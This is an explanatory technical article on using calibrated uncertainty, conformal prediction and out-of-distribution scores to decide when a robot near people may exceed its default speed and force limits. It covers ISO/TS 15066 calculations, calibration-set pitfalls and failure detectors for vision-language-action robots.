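# Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction as a gate for loosening robot speed and force limits

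## What does it mean to loosen a robot's limits when its model is confident?

Robots that work close to people normally run under cautious limits on their top speed, their distance from anyone nearby, and the force of any contact. These limits usually apply as if a person might appear at any moment, even during the many hours when nobody does. One proposal for getting more work out of these robots is to let them move faster or push harder when there is good statistical reason to trust a learned model's output about the scene. A learned model is software fitted to data, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. Otherwise the cautious limit, called the *default limit*, stays in place. The rule that decides when to loosen the limit is the *gate*.

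The limits come from factories, where collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms that share a workspace with people without a fence between them. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification for cobots, ISO/TS 15066. It describes four modes of operation, and in two of them the arm moves on its own while a person is close. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before anyone can touch it. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps how hard it can be.

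### Keeping the arm away from the person

Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between the arm and the nearest person, and the arm must stop if that distance falls below the *protective separation distance*, S_p. This is a sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) ran a KUKA LBR iiwa, a cobot with a reach of 0.8 m, at up to 1 m/s. The arm took 0.1 s to react to a stop command and another 0.43 s to stop.

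| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person covers while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.53 s = 0.85 m |
| S_r | distance the arm covers before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| S_s | distance the arm covers while braking | 0.5 m/s × 0.43 s = 0.22 m |
| C | how far a body part can intrude before the sensors register it | 0 m |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | 0 m |
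| Z_r | error in the arm's own position | 0.0001 m |

The total distance is 1.17 m. Almost three quarters of it is the person's own movement, calculated assuming they walk straight at the arm at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default walking speed. A hand can move faster than that, and each extra 0.1 m/s adds about 5 cm, so a hand swung at 3 m/s would increase the distance to roughly 1.9 m.

The two zeros are somewhat suspect. C is zero because the camera's view covered every way into the laboratory workspace. Z_d is zero because Svarny and colleagues accounted for body size separately, by adding padding around each body point that the camera tracked, which raised the working distance between the gripper and a person's wrist to 1.33 m. In a kitchen, where a hand can come out from behind an open cupboard door, C would not be zero.

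### Limiting the harm when they touch

Power and force limiting is based on what each part of the body can tolerate. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's maximum forces as 65 newtons (N) on the face, 140 N on hands and fingers, and 210 N on the back and shoulders. A force of 140 N is about the weight of a 14 kg load.

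A short calculation turns the force into a speed. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k. The energy of a collision at relative speed v is ½μv², where μ combines the mass of the body part, m_H, with the effective mass of the arm, m_R, through 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R. As the spring compresses it absorbs that energy, and at the peak force F it holds F²/2k. Setting the two equal and solving for the speed at which F reaches its limit gives

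v_max = F_max / √(μk)

So a heavier arm has to move more slowly, and so does any arm that might hit a stiffer part of the body.

The speed limit depends heavily on whether the person can recoil. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, calculated speed limits for four commercial arms striking a human hand. The hand's force limit for a brief blow is 280 N, twice the limit for sustained pressure. A hand that is free to recoil is treated as a 0.6 kg mass, which let the four arms move at 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. A hand lying against a table top cannot recoil, so Kirschner and colleagues set its mass to infinity, and the speeds fell to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s.

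They then drove the arms into a force-measuring device at these lower speeds. When the contact point was closer to the base, all four arms exceeded 280 N, with readings from 289 to 427 N. They skipped the test at the higher speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, the most their device could take. For contact with a person's back, however, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 N, which would slow an arm for no benefit. They advise against using the formula to estimate impacts on the hand at all. This matters for a gate because a default limit taken straight from the formula may already be too loose for trapped fingers.

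### Why the defaults assume the worst

Both limits are cautious because the designer lacks a piece of information and has to fill the gap with the worst case.

For speed, the missing information is what the person is about to do. Industrial systems typically do not monitor how fast people move, according to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021). Instead, they divide the floor into zones where the arm runs at full speed, runs at reduced speed or stands still. The zones have to be large enough to allow for someone heading for the arm at full pace throughout its stopping time, even if the person present is standing still with their back turned.

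Pupa and colleagues rearrange the separation formula to give the arm's highest permissible speed. With the stopping time held fixed, this limit falls by the speed assumed for the person, so assuming that people move at 1.6 m/s lowers it by 1.6 m/s. Pupa and colleagues call the usual practice overly conservative, partly because it slows arms that are moving away from the person.

A force reading doesn't show what the arm is touching. A gripper that meets 100 N of resistance gets the same reading from a swollen drawer runner as from a wrist wedged behind the handle, so without other information the designer has to cap the force as though the gripper were always pressing on a wrist. The caps are already somewhat cautious because they derive from studies of when pain begins, which is usually before injury. But they apply only to blunt contact. The specification gives no permissible force for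 sharp edges, and contact with them should not happen at all.

Some methods of recovering speed require no judgement about the scene. For example, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi simulated control software that makes an arm respond to an impact as if it were lighter, which raises v_max for the same force limit. A gate instead replaces the worst-case assumption with a model's estimate, but only if the estimate looks trustworthy.

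### The gate and its two errors

A gate has four parts: the default limit, a confidence signal, a threshold for that signal, and the looser limit that applies when the signal passes the threshold. The example below uses made-up numbers to illustrate all four.

A robot arm on a wheeled base wipes the counter and pulls open a sticking drawer in a family kitchen. Its default limits are 0.15 m/s and 100 N. The force limit is below the 140 N threshold for sustained pressure on a trapped hand. The worst reading from Kirschner and colleagues, 427 N at 0.28 m/s, scales down to about 230 N at 0.15 m/s, which is below the 280 N threshold for a brief blow. At its looser limits of 0.8 m/s and 180 N, the arm would exceed both thresholds and hurt a trapped hand.

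The gate loosens the limits only if the model finds no hand in the way and the confidence signal passes the threshold. If either condition fails, the arm returns to its *fallback*, which here means slowing to the default limit. Even when the limits are loosened, separately verified hardware enforces a *hard ceiling* of 1 m/s and 200 N that no learned component can change.

Raising the speed limit from 0.15 m/s to 0.8 m/s cuts the time for twenty metres of wiping strokes from a little over two minutes to 25 seconds. If the drawer needs 150 N to come free, the robot can open it only under the looser force limit.

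A *missed hazard* occurs when the gate opens although the looser limit is unsafe. For example, a child has curled her fingers over the edge of a drawer, but the model detects no one in the kitchen and the arm pulls with 180 N. A *false alarm* occurs when the gate stays closed although the looser limit would have been safe. For example, the model mistakes a rubber glove on the counter for a hand, so the arm stays slow and takes two minutes to wipe the counter. Missed hazards are worse because they hurt people and false alarms only waste time, but a gate that raises false alarms constantly is not worth having. For a given signal, a stricter threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms, so reducing both requires a better signal.

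The two tasks also require different predictions from the model. Fast wiping is safe if no hand can reach the arm's path before the arm has slowed down, so the model must correctly predict the next half second or so. Hard pulling is safe if nothing soft is caught between the arm and the drawer or standing where the drawer would land if it suddenly came loose. A model could predict the first reliably and the second poorly, and a single confidence number for both would hide the difference.

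Svarny and colleagues built something close to a gate that relied mainly on distance. Their arm ran at 1 m/s until a person came within a set distance, then slowed to 0.42 m/s, a speed they had calculated to be acceptable if the arm hit someone's chest. In the version that finished its task fastest, the arm stopped only when the person's head came too close.

The arm obeyed any signal to slow down at once, but returned to full speed only after a filter had confirmed that the person had left. Slowing from 1 m/s to 0.42 m/s required a margin of 0.73 m, on top of the 0.60 m needed to stop from 0.42 m/s. So the kitchen arm's gate has to close before a hand arrives, while there is still room to brake.

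Svarny and colleagues used software that located people and attached a confidence value to each body point. They discarded every detection below 0.6 because many of these were false, and they chose that threshold by running the software on a scene with no person in it. An empty scene shows how often the software detects someone who is not there, but not how often it scores a real wrist below 0.6. The system treats a discarded wrist as absent, so doubt about a person lets the robot arm go faster. The system was a demonstration, and Svarny and colleagues say it is not safety-rated, but anyone who tunes a threshold on whatever data is easiest to collect could make the same mistake.

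Three confidence signals recur in proposals for learned gates:

- *Conformal prediction* takes a model's errors on held-out examples and computes from them a margin wide enough to contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency, say 95%.
- *Out-of-distribution detection* scores how unlike the training data the current input is, as when a model trained on bright kitchens receives an image of one lit by a candle.
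- An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately for the same task, and the disagreement among their outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty.

These measures indicate how far to trust the model that detects hands, but they don't detect hands themselves. The kitchen arm's gate has two conditions because a perfectly familiar scene can still have a hand in it.

### Which standards apply, and how often a safety function may fail

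ISO 10218 is the reference standard for factory robots. ISO (2025) published the third edition of Part 1, on the robot itself, in February 2025. It has a clause on each of the two kinds of limit. Part 2, on robot applications and cells, came out the same month, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide by the consultancy IBF Solutions. The Robot Report noted that the revision also includes the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, which used to be a separate document.

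The kitchen arm falls outside all this, because ISO (2025) excludes service robots and consumer products from the scope of Part 1. Robots in homes come under ISO 13482. The first edition (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots". In June 2026 ISO still listed the second edition, which covers service robots more generally, as a final draft awaiting approval. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026", so publication may be close or may have happened since. Until ISO confirms it, the 2014 edition is the safe one to cite.

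A third standard, ISO 13849-1 (fourth edition, 2023), covers the reliability of safety controls on machinery of every kind. Its main measure is PFH_D, the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the safety function unable to do its job. Engineers estimate it from the components' failure rates, the redundancy among them and the share of faults that the system detects by testing itself. The standard defines five performance levels, from a (the weakest) to e. Level d requires a PFH_D below one in a million per hour, which is less than one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous operation, on average. Level e requires a PFH_D below one in ten million per hour.

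Machines that change speed near people can reach these levels. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in February that its MR-1, a fenceless industrial arm with a top speed of 10 m/s, had been certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, with all its safety features at level d. The claim comes from the manufacturer's own press release, though it names the certifier, SGS Fimko. The arm adjusts its speed when built-in range sensing detects moving objects nearby, so a distance measurement determines when the faster limit applies.

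The kitchen arm would rely on a model's interpretation of an image, but PFH_D covers only component failures. If the network overlooks a child's fingers while the camera and processor are working perfectly, that error does not count toward PFH_D.

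## How does conformal prediction turn past errors into a guarantee, and what does it promise?

PFH_D leaves out the network's own mistakes, so a gate needs another way to measure them. Conformal prediction measures them on held-out examples, without a theory of how the model works or an assumption about the shape of its error distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the late 1990s. The most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*, dates from 2002.

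### From 99 past errors to one threshold

Suppose the kitchen arm's model predicts where a person's wrist will be half a second from now. Its engineers want to draw a region around the predicted point that contains the real wrist 95% of the time, which allows a miss rate α of 0.05. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that in this case comes to five steps:

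1. Train the model on one set of recordings and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Choose a *nonconformity score*, a number that gets larger the worse an example fits the model. Here it is the distance between the predicted wrist and the real one.
3. Compute the score for n fresh examples, the *calibration set*. Here n is 99, and each example is a moment when someone had a hand over the counter.
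4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For each new image, keep every position whose score would be q or less.

With 99 examples, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest error, or the fifth largest. If q is 9 cm, a figure invented for illustration, the region is a ball of that radius around the predicted wrist, and the gate can check whether the arm's path stays clear of it.

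The guarantee comes from ranking the new moment's error, which nobody knows yet, among the 99 known ones. If the new moment is no different in kind from the calibration moments, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is no larger than q if it is among the 95 smallest, which has a 95% chance. In general the chance is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the chance. Taking 95% of 99 and using the 94th smallest error would give only 94% coverage, because that calculation leaves the new error out of the ranking.

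The argument works for any model, however bad. A bad model still gets 95% coverage, but its large errors make q large, so the ball fills half the kitchen and the gate rarely opens.

The choice of score matters because a fixed radius of 9 cm treats a hand resting on the counter the same as one darting for a falling cup. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a common remedy, which is to divide each error by a rough measure of the model's uncertainty, such as the disagreement within an ensemble. The threshold q then becomes a multiplier, so if q is 3, an ensemble that disagrees by 1 cm gets a radius of 3 cm and one that disagrees by 5 cm gets 15 cm. The coverage guarantee stays the same, but the wide margins go mostly to the hard cases, provided that the ensemble disagrees more when its errors are larger.

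### What belongs in the calibration set

A wrist that the model fails to detect has no predicted position, so its error is infinite. If five of the 99 examples are like that, the 95th smallest score is also infinite, and the gate never loosens the limits. This is the right result. Dropping the failed detections as unusable data, as engineers will be tempted to do, removes the errors most likely to hurt someone and makes the threshold misleadingly low.

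Calibrating on an empty kitchen also makes the guarantee less useful. If the engineers recorded 99 random moments, perhaps 95 would have nobody in view and therefore an error of zero, so the 95th smallest error would be zero too. The 95% coverage could then come entirely from moments when the system correctly found no one in an empty room. Something close to this happened when Svarny and colleagues tuned their detection threshold on a scene without people. A gate that has to avoid hands should be calibrated only on moments with hands in them.

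The calibration set also has a minimum size. The rank k cannot exceed n, the number of scores, which means n must be at least 1/α − 1. A 5% miss rate needs at least 19 examples, 1% needs 99 and 0.1% needs 999. With fewer, the only region that satisfies the guarantee is the whole kitchen. At the minimum, q is the largest error in the set, so one unusual recording can determine the margin. The minimum grows in proportion to 1/α, so it is hard to meet at the low failure rates that safety standards require.

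### The assumption behind the ranks

Conformal prediction's guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, and some dependent draws are too. Consecutive video frames usually are not. A calibration set of 99 frames from three seconds of video is roughly one example repeated with small changes.

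Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, faced this problem with recordings of pedestrians crossing a road. They calibrated on one random point from each pedestrian's trajectory and trained on the rest, so no two calibration points came from the same trajectory.

That takes care of dependence within the calibration set, but conditions can still change afterwards, such as when night falls or a sensor wears out. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, argue that a robot's observations are more like a time series than a shuffled deck. They use a method that keeps adjusting the threshold as the robot works. It doesn't require exchangeability, but its guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses, not each moment.

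### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

"95% coverage" can mean several things, and even with perfect exchangeability, the rank argument proves only *marginal coverage*, an average over both the calibration set and the new moment. If a thousand teams of engineers each recorded their own 99 moments, computed their own q and tested it on one new moment, about 950 teams would find the wrist inside their region.

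A manufacturer is only one of these teams and calibrates only once, so it needs its own q to cover enough future moments. If it happened to record 99 easy moments, its q will be too small in every robot it ships.

Probability theory gives the spread of this share. For each calibration error, consider the fraction of all future errors that are smaller than it. If the draws are independent and have no ties, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of q is the k-th smallest of the n fractions, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For the wrist example that is Beta(95, 5), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail shows how often a team draws a calibration set that leads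 to low coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that the Beta result requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone is not enough.

The table below gives the tail for three designs, calculated from the Beta formula.

| Calibration examples | Threshold | Average coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 95% | Chance that it is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95th smallest error | 95% | 44% | 2.5% |
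| 99 | 98th smallest error | 98% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 999 | 950th smallest error | 95% | 48% | less than one in a million |

So about one team in forty that follows the standard recipe with 99 examples gets more than double its target miss rate. With 999 examples that practically never happens, though coverage still falls slightly short of 95% about half the time. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes.

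Without collecting more data, a team can use the second-largest error as the threshold instead of the fifth-largest, as the middle row shows. It can then claim at least 95% coverage with 96% confidence, but the margin is wider and there are more false alarms. This claim is more useful for a safety limit because it applies to the threshold the robot actually uses.

Robotics papers have begun to report how a detector's actual error rate can differ from its target. Contreras and colleagues note that a detector calibrated for a 10% error rate might have a 60% chance of staying at or below 10% and a 90% chance of staying at or below 12%. In their own tests, they aimed for an error rate of 4% and got 4.4%.

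A short trial adds random variation of its own. In 1,000 future moments the wrist model should miss 50 times on average, but the standard deviation is about 23, and most of it comes from which moments happened to be in the calibration set. A count of 80 misses therefore doesn't show that anyone made a mistake in the calibration. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution for a finite batch like this one.

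### Coverage for one kind of situation

Marginal coverage also averages over situations. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. A method that always covers the larger group and never covers the smaller one has 90% coverage. In the kitchen, suppose that 95% of hands are in plain view and 5% come out from behind an open cupboard door. The wrist model could miss every hidden hand and still reach 95% coverage by covering all the visible ones.

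No method can usefully guarantee 95% coverage for every possible camera image without further assumptions, a result that *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits to Vovk, and to Lei and Wasserman. When the inputs vary continuously, as camera images in effect do, any method that achieves this coverage for every possible distribution must return regions of infinite expected size.

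Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof that can be illustrated in the kitchen. For any exact camera image and any wrist position, even one as absurd as the far end of the hallway, there is a possible world in which that image turns up once in a billion frames and the wrist is then always in that position. A method that gives 95% coverage for each image in every possible world has to include the hallway for that image at least 95% of the time. But a calibration set from that world almost certainly does not contain the image, so it looks like one from the ordinary world, and the method has to include the hallway there as well. The same argument applies to every other position, so the region ends up covering everywhere.

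The options are to assume, for instance, that similar images have similar errors, or to accept a weaker guarantee. Sorting the calibration examples into a modest number of groups and computing a separate threshold for each gives coverage within each group, because the rank argument then applies there. Hidden hands would get their own q, probably much larger than the q for hands in plain view.

Every group needs its own minimum of 1/α − 1 examples, though. Grouping hands by whether they belong to an adult or a child, whether they are bare, gloved or half-hidden, and whether the light is bright or dim makes twelve groups, which together need at least 228 examples at α = 0.05 and 1,188 at α = 0.01. The robot also has to predict which group a hand belongs to, and if that prediction is wrong, the arm applies the wrong threshold.

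Engineers can also group past cases by what actually happened, which the robot does not need to know in advance. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) did this for quadcopters. A person watched flights and stopped each one when it became unsafe, and the researchers calibrated a warning system on those unsafe states alone. The system is then guaranteed to fail to warn in at most a chosen fraction of unsafe flights. This is much closer to a bound on missed hazards than the plain 95%, and the researchers aimed to make it work with as few as 25 unsafe examples. The guarantee still averages over all the ways a flight can go wrong, so the system could miss one rare kind of failure every time.

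### Coverage over a whole motion

Suppose a wiping stroke takes two seconds and the model predicts the wrist's position ten times a second. If the twenty errors were independent and each prediction had 95% coverage, the chance that all twenty regions contained the wrist would be 0.95^20, or 36%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that (1 − α)^m is a lower bound on this chance for m independent cases, and that the true figure approaches it as the calibration set grows. Errors within a single stroke are not independent, since an error in predicting a reaching arm in one frame will probably recur in the next. The real figure is therefore probably above 36%, but we can't calculate it from the single-moment guarantee alone.

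Conformal prediction can handle errors that depend on each other over time by treating a whole motion as one example. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) scores each recorded run of a system by its largest error at any sampling time. Engineers rank the runs by score to set a threshold that, with probability at least 1 − α, bounds the error at all sampling times of a new run simultaneously. This requires the runs to be exchangeable, but the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way.

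For the kitchen arm, this means recording 99 strokes instead of 99 moments. It also makes q larger, since each stroke contributes its largest error. The recordings must include the wrist's true position throughout each stroke, which takes something like a motion-capture system. Contreras and colleagues also avoid the dependence between frames by taking one point per trajectory, but their guarantee covers only a single moment.

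Jahanshahi and Chen cover the time between predictions by assuming a limit on how fast the error can grow. That limit has to come from physics, because the calibration data does not supply it. The error added between predictions can exceed the statistical margin. If the model treats a hand as still and the hand starts moving at 3 m/s, the error grows by 30 cm in the 0.1 seconds before the next prediction, more than three times the 9 cm margin.

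The same arithmetic applies over longer stretches. With 95% coverage per stroke, independent strokes and a large calibration set, at least one miss becomes more likely than not after 14 strokes. Most misses are harmless because the wrist leaves its predicted region in a direction away from the robot arm. Coverage measures how often the prediction fails, but how often someone gets hurt also depends on where the robot arm is at the time.

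### Coverage when the gate is open

A miss matters only when the gate is open, because the default limit protects the hand when the gate is closed. The relevant miss rate is therefore the rate among moments when the gate is open, and marginal coverage does not guarantee that this rate stays at or below 5%.

A 95% coverage guarantee can hold even if every miss occurs while the gate is open. Over 1,000 moments with a hand over the counter, 95% coverage means 50 misses on average. Suppose the gate opens in 200 of these moments. If the misses were spread evenly, 10 of them would fall in the open moments. But all 50 could fall there, making the miss rate 25% while the gate is open, when misses matter, and zero the rest of the time.

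Gating pushes the misses toward the bad end of that range. If the model places the wrist too near the arm, the gate stays closed and the robot loses a little time, but if it places the wrist too far away, the gate opens. Opening the gate on the model's own prediction therefore selects for errors in the dangerous direction. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same effect in drug discovery, where researchers follow up only the candidates that look most promising, and coverage among those may be far below the nominal rate.

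Engineers can make a crude but valid correction by lowering α, because if the gate opens in a fraction g of moments, the miss rate among open moments is at most α/g. To keep that rate to at most 5% with g = 0.2, they can set α to 1%, which needs at least 99 calibration examples. But a smaller α widens the region, so the gate opens less often, g falls, and α has to shrink again.

A better approach is to calibrate on the open moments directly. The engineers first fix the opening rule, for example that the predicted wrist must be at least 40 cm from the arm's path. They keep only the calibration moments that satisfy the rule. If 1,000 recordings leave 200 such moments, q is the 191st smallest of those 200 errors. If q is below 40 cm, a wrist will reach the arm's path in at most 5% of open moments, averaged over calibration sets as before. If q is 55 cm, the rule is too loose, and the engineers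 have to write a stricter one and test it on fresh recordings.

They need the fresh recordings because choosing a rule by its results on the calibration set is another form of selection. The same problem arises when a team calibrates two wrist models on the same 99 moments and keeps the one with the smaller errors. That model may be better, or its errors may be smaller on those 99 moments by chance, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds for it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about robots and other agents that choose how boldly to act. Picking the boldest behaviour that still looks safe tends to select behaviours whose risk has been underestimated.

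The statistics are simple in the 40 cm example because the selection rule does not depend on the calibration scores. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) treats the case where the rule does use the calibration data, as when the gate opens whenever the ball of radius q is clear of the arm. It aims for *selection-conditional coverage*, which is coverage given that the rule has picked this particular case. Stricter versions also condition on how many cases the rule picked, or on exactly which ones. The basic version is the one to require of a gate. It still averages over all the moments when the gate is open, so a gate could meet it and do badly on the few that involve a child's hand.

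### Bounding an average loss

So far, a miss has counted the same whether the wrist is a centimetre or half a metre outside its region. *Conformal risk control* replaces the yes-or-no miss with a loss between 0 and 1 that the engineers define, and it bounds the average loss. It requires a setting, usually written λ, that the engineers can raise without ever increasing the loss.

In the kitchen, λ could be the radius of the margin. Let the loss be 0 if the wrist is inside the margin, growing in proportion to the distance outside it and reaching 1 at 20 cm. The method takes the smallest margin for which

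(sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 is the loss for the new moment, set to its worst possible value. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the calibration losses may add up to at most 4. Four wrists 20 cm outside the margin would reach that limit, as would sixteen wrists 5 cm outside. If the loss is instead 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, at most four of the 99 errors may exceed the margin. The margin is then the 95th smallest error, as in ordinary conformal prediction, which is a special case of risk control.

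Grading errors by severity suits a safety problem, but bounding the average loss is less suitable because it still allows rare, severe errors. An average loss of 0.05 can mean a slight overshoot at most moments or the worst possible outcome at one moment in twenty. Engineers who care mainly about the worst outcomes should assign the full loss of 1 to any error that could injure someone, which means the method again limits only how often misses occur.

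The requirement on λ also fails when λ controls what the robot does instead of how wide a margin it leaves. Slowing the arm down lowers the force of any contact, but it also keeps the arm in people's way for longer, so the number of contacts could go up. Prinster and colleagues extend risk control to such cases by accepting a setting only if it and every more cautious setting kept the average loss within the limit on the calibration data. Their guarantee requires the loss to change smoothly with the setting, and the chosen setting to stay nearly the same when one calibration example is swapped out. On artificial losses that rose and fell, their method stayed within its target while the standard method exceeded it. Their other experiments covered medical question answering, deciding which data to collect next, and designing biological molecules, but not robots near people.

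## How can a robot tell that a situation is unfamiliar, and which error does its threshold limit?

Conformal prediction works with any score, so a gate's usefulness depends on the score and on the examples used to set its threshold. Most proposed scores measure how far an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), because models tend to make more mistakes on kinds of input missing from their training. Other scores are designed to predict failure directly.

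### Disagreement within an ensemble

Suppose the kitchen arm has an ensemble of five wrist models, trained on the same recordings but with different random starting weights. On a centimetre grid over the counter, they predict the wrist at (34, 22), (26, 18), (31, 18), (29, 22) and (30, 20), which average to (30, 20).

The variance of these answers is 8.5 along the counter and 4 across it, and the covariance between the two directions is 3. (Each figure is a sum over the five models divided by four.) The models disagree most along a diagonal, though, and the variance along that diagonal is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For variances a and c and covariance b, it is

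λ_max = (a + c)/2 + √(((a − c)/2)² + b²) = 6.25 + 3.75 = 10

This means a standard deviation of about 3.2 cm in the most uncertain direction. The gate opens only if λ_max is below its threshold. Contreras and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble to decide when to distrust their pedestrian forecasts.

If all five answers shifted 15 cm to the left, the covariance matrix would stay exactly the same, because it measures how far the answers are from each other, not from the wrist. Models trained on the same recordings also share the gaps in those recordings. If only adults appear in them, all five models may mistake a toddler's fingers for part of the drawer handle, and λ_max will then be close to zero.

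Running five large models also takes a lot of computation. Drawing several answers from one model and measuring how much they vary takes less. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested this on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Drawing ten actions instead of one slowed a VLA called π0 by a factor of 1.5 and a variant called π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2. All ten answers come from the same weights, so they share even more errors than an ensemble's answers do.

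### Gradients, distances and probes

A gradient-based score needs only one model. It measures how much the model's output for a given input depends on weights that the training data barely constrained.

A model with two weights shows the idea. Suppose it predicts the wrist's position from how far the person's arm is extended and how bright the room is, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Arm extension varied a lot in the training data and brightness hardly at all, so the squared values add up to 100 for extension and 1 for brightness. The score for a new input is then

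x₁²/100 + x₂²/1

If arm extension and brightness (x₁ and x₂) were uncorrelated, one unit of extension adds 0.01 to the score and one unit of brightness adds 1, so an odd arm position barely changes the score while candlelight changes it much more. In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight takes the place of x₁ and x₂. The matrix for millions of weights is too big to store, so engineers approximate it, and every image requires an extra backward pass through the network.

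Feature-based scores use the long lists of numbers, called features, that a network's layers compute from each image. Engineers can store the features of the training examples and score a new image by its distance to the nearest few. This method is simple, but it works only if the features encode whatever makes a situation dangerous.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does not store the examples. It attaches a random string of +1s and −1s to each step of each successful demonstration, and trains a small network to predict the string from the VLA's features. Because the strings are random, the best possible prediction for a state that occurs n times is the average of its n strings, and the mean square of that average is 1/n. A state that occurred a hundred times scores about 0.01, and one that occurred once scores about 1. The network also receives the step number, because an open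 gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift.

Probes predict failure directly instead of measuring familiarity. Gu and colleagues train a network of one or two layers to output a failure score from the features in a VLA's last layer, which adds less than a millisecond per step. They train it on successful and failed runs of several tasks, hoping that failures look similar across tasks. In simulation they often did. For example, the features of π0-FAST's failed runs clustered together regardless of the task. On a real arm, where the thirteen tasks were more varied, the successes and failures did not separate clearly.

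### Normal examples limit false alarms

A conformal threshold calibrated on normal moments limits false alarms, but not missed dangers. For example, a detector could ignore the camera and output a random number between 0 and 1. If it is calibrated on 99 normal moments to sound an alarm above the 95th smallest score, it will sound on 5% of normal moments, which satisfies the conformal guarantee. It will also miss 95% of dangerous moments.

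The same random numbers can meet the opposite guarantee. Calibrate them on 99 dangerous moments so that the alarm sounds on 95% of those, and it will also sound on 95% of normal moments. In symbols, the two guarantees are

- calibrated on normal examples: P(alarm | normal) ≤ α
- calibrated on unsafe examples: P(no alarm | unsafe) ≤ α

An alarm keeps the gate's default limit in place. A threshold set from normal examples limits false alarms, while one set from hazardous examples limits missed hazards. If the threshold comes from normal examples, lowering α, the allowed false-alarm rate, from 5% to 1% raises the threshold, so the alarm sounds less often and the gate opens more. An engineer who confuses the two errors can therefore make the robot less safe while trying to be cautious.

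Failure detectors for VLAs commonly use normal examples. Gu and colleagues ran three VLAs on ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with fifty runs per task, and held out three tasks. They trained the probe on 60% of the runs from the other seven tasks and calibrated its threshold on the successful runs among the rest, roughly 75 to 120 depending on the VLA. The threshold varies over the course of a run, and at α = 0.05 a new successful run should have a 95% chance of staying below it from start to finish.

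On the held-out tasks, the false alarm rate was close to its limit α in two of the five combinations of VLA and test, and above it in the other three. The tasks used to set the threshold were not exchangeable with the held-out ones.

Another problem is that "successful" here means only that the robot finished the task. If the kitchen arm crushes a finger while pulling the drawer open, the run still counts as a success and would go into the calibration set as an example of normal behaviour.

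*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) calibrates on normal demonstrations because nobody can list every failure in advance. The system tracks the objects on a table. Its better score combines how far each object strays from its paths in expert demonstrations with how far pairs of objects depart from their usual correlation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between alarms and real failures, alarms based on this score reached 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, against 0.22 and 0.33 for the strongest competing detectors.

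However, the chosen α was a poor predictor of how often the alarm sounded. At an α of 0.05, the alarm flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal steps, and at 0.99 it flagged only 10% to 15%. This is partly because the threshold applies to whole episodes, while these figures count single steps.

The best value of α also depended on the score. It was between 0.05 and 0.15 for the score above, and between 0.85 and 0.99 for another, which predicts where the objects will go next. An engineer can find the best value only by testing on failures, so a method that sets its threshold without failures may still need them to choose α.

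### Unsafe examples limit missed hazards of the same kind

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues) sets the alarm threshold using only examples that turned out to be unsafe. It sorts them by how safe the model had predicted they would be. The alarm then sounds unless the predicted safety of a new moment is higher than that of nearly all these examples.

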